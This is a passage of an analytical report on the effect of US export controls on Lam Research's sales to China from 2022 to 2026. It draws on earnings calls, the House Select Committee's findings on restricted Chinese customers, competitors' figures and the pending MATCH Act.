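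These orders were also profitable. Lam's gross margin reached 47.9% in the September 2023 quarter, almost two percentage points higher than before the rule. The company attributed the increase mainly to a "favorable customer mix". This fits Bettinger's remark a year earlier that losing Chinese customers had lowered the margin.

### Could the figures test the estimate?

The best evidence for Lam's estimate comes from the first months of 2023. Between the September 2022 and March 2023 quarters, revenue from China fell by 44% and revenue from elsewhere fell by 15%. Bettinger attributed the decline in China from December to March largely to the restrictions. If revenue from China had also fallen by 15%, it would have been about $450 million higher in the March quarter. That is $1.8 billion a year, slightly below the bottom of Lam's range.

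This method gives a different answer for each quarter. For the June quarter it puts the loss at about $190 million, or less than $0.8 billion a year. For the September quarter it implies that the rule raised Lam's Chinese revenue by about $900 million, which is implausible. Comparing China with other countries works only if their demand would have moved together without the rule. That was not the case in 2023, when the largest customers elsewhere were cutting back while many Chinese fabs were expanding.

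One remark on the October 2023 call does suggest that Lam was missing out on real sales. Lam raised its estimate of worldwide spending on fab equipment in 2023 from the mid-$70 billion range to about $80 billion, partly because of spending by restricted fabs in China, but left its own revenue forecast unchanged. Apparently those fabs were still buying machines, but not from Lam. Lam did not say how much they had spent, so the remark cannot confirm the $2 billion to $2.5 billion estimate either.

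A proper test of the estimate would need the restricted customers' orders from before October 2022 and their purchases afterwards. Lam has the order figures but did not report them separately to investors.

### The job cuts

In January 2023 Lam announced it would cut about 1,300 jobs, 7% of its workforce. By the April call the number had grown to about 1,400, and Lam had also let go 700 temporary workers. Data Center Dynamics' *Chipmaking equipment company Lam Research to lay off 1,300 employees* dates their dismissal to December 2022. Severance cost about $99 million, more than the $80 million Lam first expected. By the end of 2023 Lam had dismissed about 1,650 employees under the same plan.

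Attributing all of these job cuts to the export rule would be wrong. In its January filing, Lam cited only the economic environment and its future opportunities as reasons for the cuts. On the call that week (Lam Research, *LRCX Q2 2023 Earnings Call*, 2023), the company told investors that the new restrictions were "further impacting equipment demand in a declining market", and then announced the layoffs because it expected less business that year. The clearest ranking of causes is in the report for the December 2023 quarter, which attributes the weak year primarily to the memory market and mentions the restrictions in China as an additional cause.

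Lam's headcount had also grown by more than 30% in about five quarters, an analyst noted on the October 2022 call, and Archer said the company had needed the people to meet unprecedented demand. Lam would probably have cut jobs even without the export controls, because worldwide spending on fab equipment was about to fall by some $20 billion, as Bloomberg's *Lam Research to Cut 7% of Workforce After Forecast Disappoints* reported from the January call. The loss of its Chinese customers may have made the cuts larger, but Lam never said by how much.

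### KLA and Applied Materials

KLA, which makes machines that inspect and measure wafers, also estimated its lost revenue in October 2022. A summary of its call, *September 2022 Quarter Financials and Analyst Call* (2022), gives a range of $600 million to $900 million for 2023, with services making up 10 to 15%. That was about 6 to 8% of KLA's annualised revenue, against 10 to 12% for Lam. The difference makes sense because KLA depended less on memory. It expected memory to provide 24% of its systems sales in the December quarter, whereas Lam had just reported 52%. KLA called its figure a "gross" impact, so it too left out any sales it might gain elsewhere.

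Applied Materials had likewise warned investors that the rule would reduce its sales. Yet Applied Materials' *2023 Annual Report* (2023) announced record revenue for fiscal 2023, which ended in October and covered almost exactly the first year of the rule. Over the four quarters closest to that period, Lam's revenue fell by 12%. Both companies were American, sold etching and deposition machines, and faced the same restrictions in China. Lam's heavier dependence on NAND is the most likely reason its sales fell while those of Applied Materials rose.

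## Lam's sales to China from 2024 to 2026

Two years after the October 7 rule, Lam was selling more to China than before it. Its sales of machines, parts and service there were about $6 billion in 2024, compared with roughly $4.9 billion in 2023 and $5.5 billion in 2022. Members of Congress wanted to know who the customers were.

### The House investigation

In November 2024 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party asked the five largest toolmakers for unpublished sales records. It wanted each company's top 30 Chinese customers, its licence applications since January 2021 and the number of machines of each model the company had shipped. It also asked how much revenue came from Chinese companies on US government lists, and how much of that came from companies that were already listed when they bought.

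Lam was slow to answer the committee. In a letter to Archer of February 10, 2025, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) complained that Lam had missed the original deadline of December 1 and then a later one, December 19, that Lam had proposed. The committee's leaders gave Lam until February 21 and mentioned "compulsory process", which would mean a subpoena. They made the complaint public the day they sent the letter, in the committee's *Select Committee on China Calls Out Lam Research* (2025). When the committee published its findings in October 2025, it wrote that all five toolmakers had cooperated.

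The committee took the companies' figures as accurate. It published mostly totals and percentages, so outsiders cannot see what any one customer bought from Lam. It did not investigate whether the toolmakers had complied with export law, and wrote that its findings "do not claim or posit" that any of them had broken it.

The committee called a company "restricted" if it or a known parent was on any of three lists: the Entity List, a Treasury list that limits American investment, or a Defense Department list of companies the department links to the Chinese military. Only the Entity List imposes a licence requirement on exports, so a sale to a restricted company could be legal without a licence.

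### Which Chinese companies bought from Lam

Companies that were already restricted when they bought provided 29% of Lam's Chinese revenue in fiscal 2023, which ended in June 2023, and 7% in fiscal 2024. The committee also counted sales to every company restricted by February 2025, including those restricted only after they bought. Those sales rose from $1.7 billion, or 39% of Lam's Chinese revenue, in fiscal 2023 to $3.7 billion, or 59%, in fiscal 2024.

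The 59% includes the 7%, because a company that was restricted in 2024 was still restricted in February 2025 unless the government had removed it from the lists. Subtracting the 7% from the 59% gives Lam's sales to companies that the government restricted only after they had bought from Lam. The dollar amounts in this table are approximations calculated from the committee's percentages.

| Lam's customers in China | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 |
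|---|---|---|
| Already restricted when they bought | $1.3 billion (29%) | $0.4 billion (7%) |
| Restricted later, by February 2025 | $0.4 billion (10%) | $3.3 billion (52%) |
| Not restricted by February 2025 | $2.7 billion (61%) | $2.6 billion (41%) |
| Total | $4.4 billion | $6.3 billion |

Lam's sales to the Chinese companies that were later restricted grew about eightfold in a year. These sales account for all of the growth in Lam's Chinese revenue, since sales to its other Chinese customers fell.

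### Did Lam redirect its sales?

The committee inferred that Lam "may have shifted some sales" from restricted companies to others that were replacing them. It did not name the replacements, but wrote that the government restricted them later, potentially in December 2024. BIS added SwaySure, Pengxinxu (PST) and SiEn to the Entity List that month, so they are plausible candidates. All three were among every toolmaker's top 30 Chinese customers. In October 2024, the committee's leaders had told the Commerce Department that the three appeared to belong to a hidden network of fabs working for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip-design company.

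Already restricted companies' share of Lam's Chinese revenue fell by 22 percentage points, while the share of companies restricted later, by February 2025, rose by 42 points. Sales to the first group fell by $0.9 billion and sales to the second rose by about $2.9 billion, so even if all the lost sales had moved to substitutes, that would explain less than a third of the growth. Part of the committee's case rests on an apparent match between the 22-point fall and a 20-point rise in the share of all companies restricted by February 2025, but that rise is a net figure that already includes the fall.

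Lam also did not need to take machines from one customer to supply another, because its total revenue was falling and it had spare capacity. If there was a shift, Chinese buyers probably made it by ordering through companies that could still import. The committee has some evidence for this. An agency of the Shenzhen city government owns SwaySure and Pengxinxu, and one of the agency's subsidiaries owns Pengxinwei, a Huawei-linked fab that BIS put on the Entity List in December 2022.

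Lam attributed its 2023 sales in China to real demand from fabs making older kinds of chips. Some toolmakers told the committee that they shipped Chinese orders left over from 2021 and 2022 because customers elsewhere had cut their spending. Orders placed before October 2022 could not have been a response to the October 7 rule, but the committee does not say how much of the backlog was that old or whether Lam was one of these toolmakers.

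Strong general demand should have raised sales to other Chinese customers too, but those sales fell slightly. This is only a mild objection, because the third row of the table includes foreign-owned memory fabs in China, which were probably buying less during the downturn. The government was also more likely to restrict companies that were expanding quickly, so the companies restricted by 2025 will tend to be ones that had already grown fast.

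Tokyo Electron is a useful comparison because US law left it mostly free to keep supplying restricted companies. The share of its Chinese revenue from companies restricted later also grew, from about 23% to 30%, so these companies were buying more even from a supplier with little reason to seek replacement customers. But Lam's increase was far larger, which suggests that the US restrictions affected where its sales went.

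Fiscal 2023 began in June 2022, and YMTC joined the Entity List that December, so anything it bought from Lam in the summer of 2022 counts as a sale to a company restricted later. Lam stopped supplying covered fabs in October, so YMTC probably accounts for little of the $1.3 billion in sales to already restricted companies. SMIC, on the Entity List since 2020, is a more likely source. The fall from 29% to 7% is therefore a poor measure of what Lam lost to the October 7 rule.

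BIS may well have approved many of those sales. When it listed SMIC, it set a presumption of denial only for equipment "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm or below, and reviewed other applications case by case. The committee found that BIS had approved 110 of 196 applications from one unnamed toolmaker to supply SMIC and its affiliates, and denied 22. It had approved 39 of 66 applications from a second unnamed toolmaker and denied five. The rest were pending or had been returned without a decision.

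The sales figures show that most of Lam's growth in China came from companies the United States soon came to regard as a threat, but not that Lam steered sales to them to get around the rules. To test whether it did, one would need to know when each customer placed its orders and whether its fab made chips that a restricted company could no longer make.

### Competition from Tokyo Electron and ASML

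American chip companies had warned BIS in 2023 that buyers would turn to foreign suppliers if controls bound only American exporters. In fiscal 2024, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam together sold $786 million of equipment to companies that were already restricted. Tokyo Electron sold them $1.23 billion and ASML $2.98 billion. The three American companies' sales to such customers had fallen by 56% since fiscal 2022, while the two foreign companies' sales had more than tripled. (A footnote in the committee's report contradicts the American decline, apparently because it swaps the definitions of a restricted company.)

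ASML's $2.98 billion is weak evidence of Lam's losses, because ASML mainly sells lithography machines and a fab that buys one still needs etchers. Tokyo Electron competes directly with Lam in etching and deposition, so some of its $1.23 billion probably replaced American sales.

The tripling overstates how much business moved, because the US government kept adding companies to its lists between 2022 and 2024. Whenever it listed another of a foreign toolmaker's customers, the toolmaker's sales to "restricted" companies would rise even if it kept selling the same amount to the same customers.

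Lam's own remarks are better evidence that it was losing orders. On the January 2025 call (*Lam Research's LRCX Q2 2025 Earnings Call*, 2025), Bettinger explained why Lam's forecast for NAND might differ from a competitor's. He said some of that year's spending would be in China "with the customer we can't sell to". He did not name the customer, but YMTC is the obvious candidate.

The committee agreed with the industry that American toolmakers were at a disadvantage, but its solution was for Japan and the Netherlands to adopt the American restrictions. If they refused, it wanted the United States to apply the restrictions to foreign machines containing chips made with American technology.

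### Chinese toolmakers

Chinese toolmakers held 14% of their home market in 2023, up from 6% in 2020, according to research that the committee cites. Their share of the world market rose from 1.3% to 3.2%. Several compete directly with Lam. AMEC makes etchers, Piotech makes deposition machines, and NAURA makes both.

Another rival, SiCarrier, wants to replace Lam and belongs to the same Shenzhen agency as SwaySure and Pengxinxu, which were both Lam customers. One SiCarrier subsidiary appears to make etching equipment. The committee wrote that SiCarrier had raised $2.8 billion for a quarter stake in another subsidiary, but the headline of the Reuters article it cites says only that the company was seeking the money.

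It is hard to tell how much of this growth export controls caused. China had been trying to build its own toolmakers since at least 2015, and their share was growing before October 2022. Still, a fab that cannot buy from Lam has a strong reason to try a Chinese etcher and help its maker improve it. The committee argued that narrow controls make this easier, because Chinese companies can replace the few banned machines one at a time while they learn from fabs full of foreign equipment. It thought a much broader ban would slow them down by forcing them to replace everything at once. But such a ban would also give Chinese toolmakers the sales that Lam and the others had to give up.

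The Chinese companies may have kept gaining ground. They dominated the exhibition floor at SEMICON China 2026, an industry trade fair, while Applied Materials and ASML kept a low profile, according to DIGITIMES's *US MATCH Act tightens chip tool controls*. However, an exhibition floor is a poor guide to sales, and Lam's revenue in China was still growing.

### What the later rules cost Lam

In December 2024 BIS added SwaySure, Pengxinxu, SiEn and others to the Entity List. It also extended its controls to many machines made outside the United States, including in Malaysia, where Lam has a factory. Bettinger estimated on Lam's January 2025 call that the company would lose about $700 million of the revenue it had expected in 2025, slightly more of it in the second half.

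That is small compared with the $3.3 billion that companies restricted later spent in fiscal 2024. Some of them may have finished equipping their fabs and planned to buy less. But much of the $3.3 billion probably came from companies that Lam could still supply in 2025. CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, may be one. The Defense Department added it to its list in January 2025, but it was not on the Entity List, so Lam could supply it without a licence for any building that made only older chips. The committee counted CXMT as a customer of four of the five toolmakers but didn't say which four. If CXMT bought heavily from Lam, the idea of substitutes for SMIC and YMTC is even weaker, because CXMT makes a different kind of chip.

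The next rule, in September 2025, extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed companies. Until then, a toolmaker could often supply an unlisted subsidiary of a listed company without a licence. On the October 2025 call, Archer told investors that the rule would cost Lam about $200 million in the December quarter and $600 million in 2026 (Lam Research (2025)). Applied Materials expected to lose $600 million to $710 million in its fiscal 2026, according to The Next Web.

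Less than three weeks after Archer spoke, BIS suspended the affiliate rule for a year as part of a trade truce with China. The suspension was due to last until November 9, 2026, covering most of the year for which Lam had forecast the $600 million loss. Unless the government extended the suspension, the rule has since come back into force. The suspension did not lift the December 2024 listings, which are a separate measure.

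Adding Lam's estimates for the three rules does not give a total cost, because each compares one year's sales with what Lam had expected just before the rule. Its forecasts for 2025 and 2026 already excluded customers it lost in 2022.

### Revenue to September 2026

The table below gives Lam's revenue in selected quarters. The 2024 figures come from the January 2025 call. The 2025 and 2026 figures come from Lam Research (2026), Lam Research's July 2026 release, The Next Web, EconoTimes' *Lam Says U.S. Export Rules Limit China Revenue* (2026) and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lam Research beat estimates but shares sold off after Q1 2027 filing* (2026). Where a source gives only China's share, the dollar amount is calculated from that share.

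| Quarter ending | Total revenue ($ billion) | China's share | Revenue from China ($ billion) | Revenue from elsewhere ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 4.17 | 37% | 1.54 | 2.63 |
| December 2024 | 4.38 | 31% | 1.36 | 3.02 |
| September 2025 | 5.3 | 43% | 2.28 | 3.0 |
| March 2026 | 5.84 | 34% | 1.99 | 3.86 |
| June 2026 | 6.72 | 26% | 1.75 | 4.97 |
| September 2026 | 8.22 | 35% | 2.89 | 5.33 |

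In the quarter that ended on September 27, 2026, Lam's revenue from China was nearly double that of the last quarter before the October 7 rule and 27% higher than a year earlier. China's share of Lam's total revenue still fell over that year, from 43% to 35%, because revenue from the rest of the world grew by about three-quarters as chipmakers rushed to expand production for AI.

Archer had expected China to provide less than 30% of revenue in 2026. It provided about 32% over the first three quarters. If Lam meets its revenue forecast of $8.6 billion for the December quarter, China would have to provide about 25% or less of that quarter's revenue for its share of the year to fall below 30%. The suspension of the affiliate rule may be one reason Archer's forecast was too low.

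According to EconoTimes, Lam told investors in its filing for the September quarter that expanded licence requirements had limited its access to China and reduced its revenue, and that the effect could grow. It also told them that the requirements exposed it to more foreign competition. The rules could have reduced revenue even in a record quarter, since Lam might have sold still more without them. But companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and Lam gave no figure for the lost sales.

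### The MATCH Act

Congress may soon change the rules again. In April 2026 a bipartisan group of senators announced the MATCH Act, a bill to align allied countries' controls on chip equipment with American ones (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts' *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026)). An early text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), names five Chinese companies that make or design chips: CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC.

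The MATCH Act would restrict Lam's competitors more than Lam. One clause covers servicing machines already in Chinese fabs. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out that American toolmakers are already barred from this work at the fabs concerned, while ASML and Tokyo Electron can still do it. A Chinese fab that lost Tokyo Electron's engineers could not hire Lam's instead, so Lam would gain little business directly.

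Lam could lose sales to CXMT and Hua Hong if the final law covers all of their fabs, including those that make only older chips. The bill would also make the restrictions on the five companies harder to undo. BIS can relax its own rules, as it did with the affiliate rule, but Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* notes that loosening the bill's restrictions would take another act of Congress.

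The committee's own proposals would cost Lam far more. It recommended a presumption of denial for exports of equipment that can process 300 mm wafers, the size modern fabs use, to anywhere in China. This would cover most of the equipment an advanced fab needs, including etchers that Lam can now sell to Chinese fabs making older chips.

Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that lawmakers moved in July 2026 to put three export-control measures into the annual defence bill. The MATCH Act appears to be one of them. On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three such bills. According to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, his was the last approval needed. The best known of the three, the AI Overwatch Act, would restrict sales of Nvidia's AI chips but not affect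 Lam's machines. As of December 4, congressional leaders had not released the final text of the defence bill, and Congress had not passed it.
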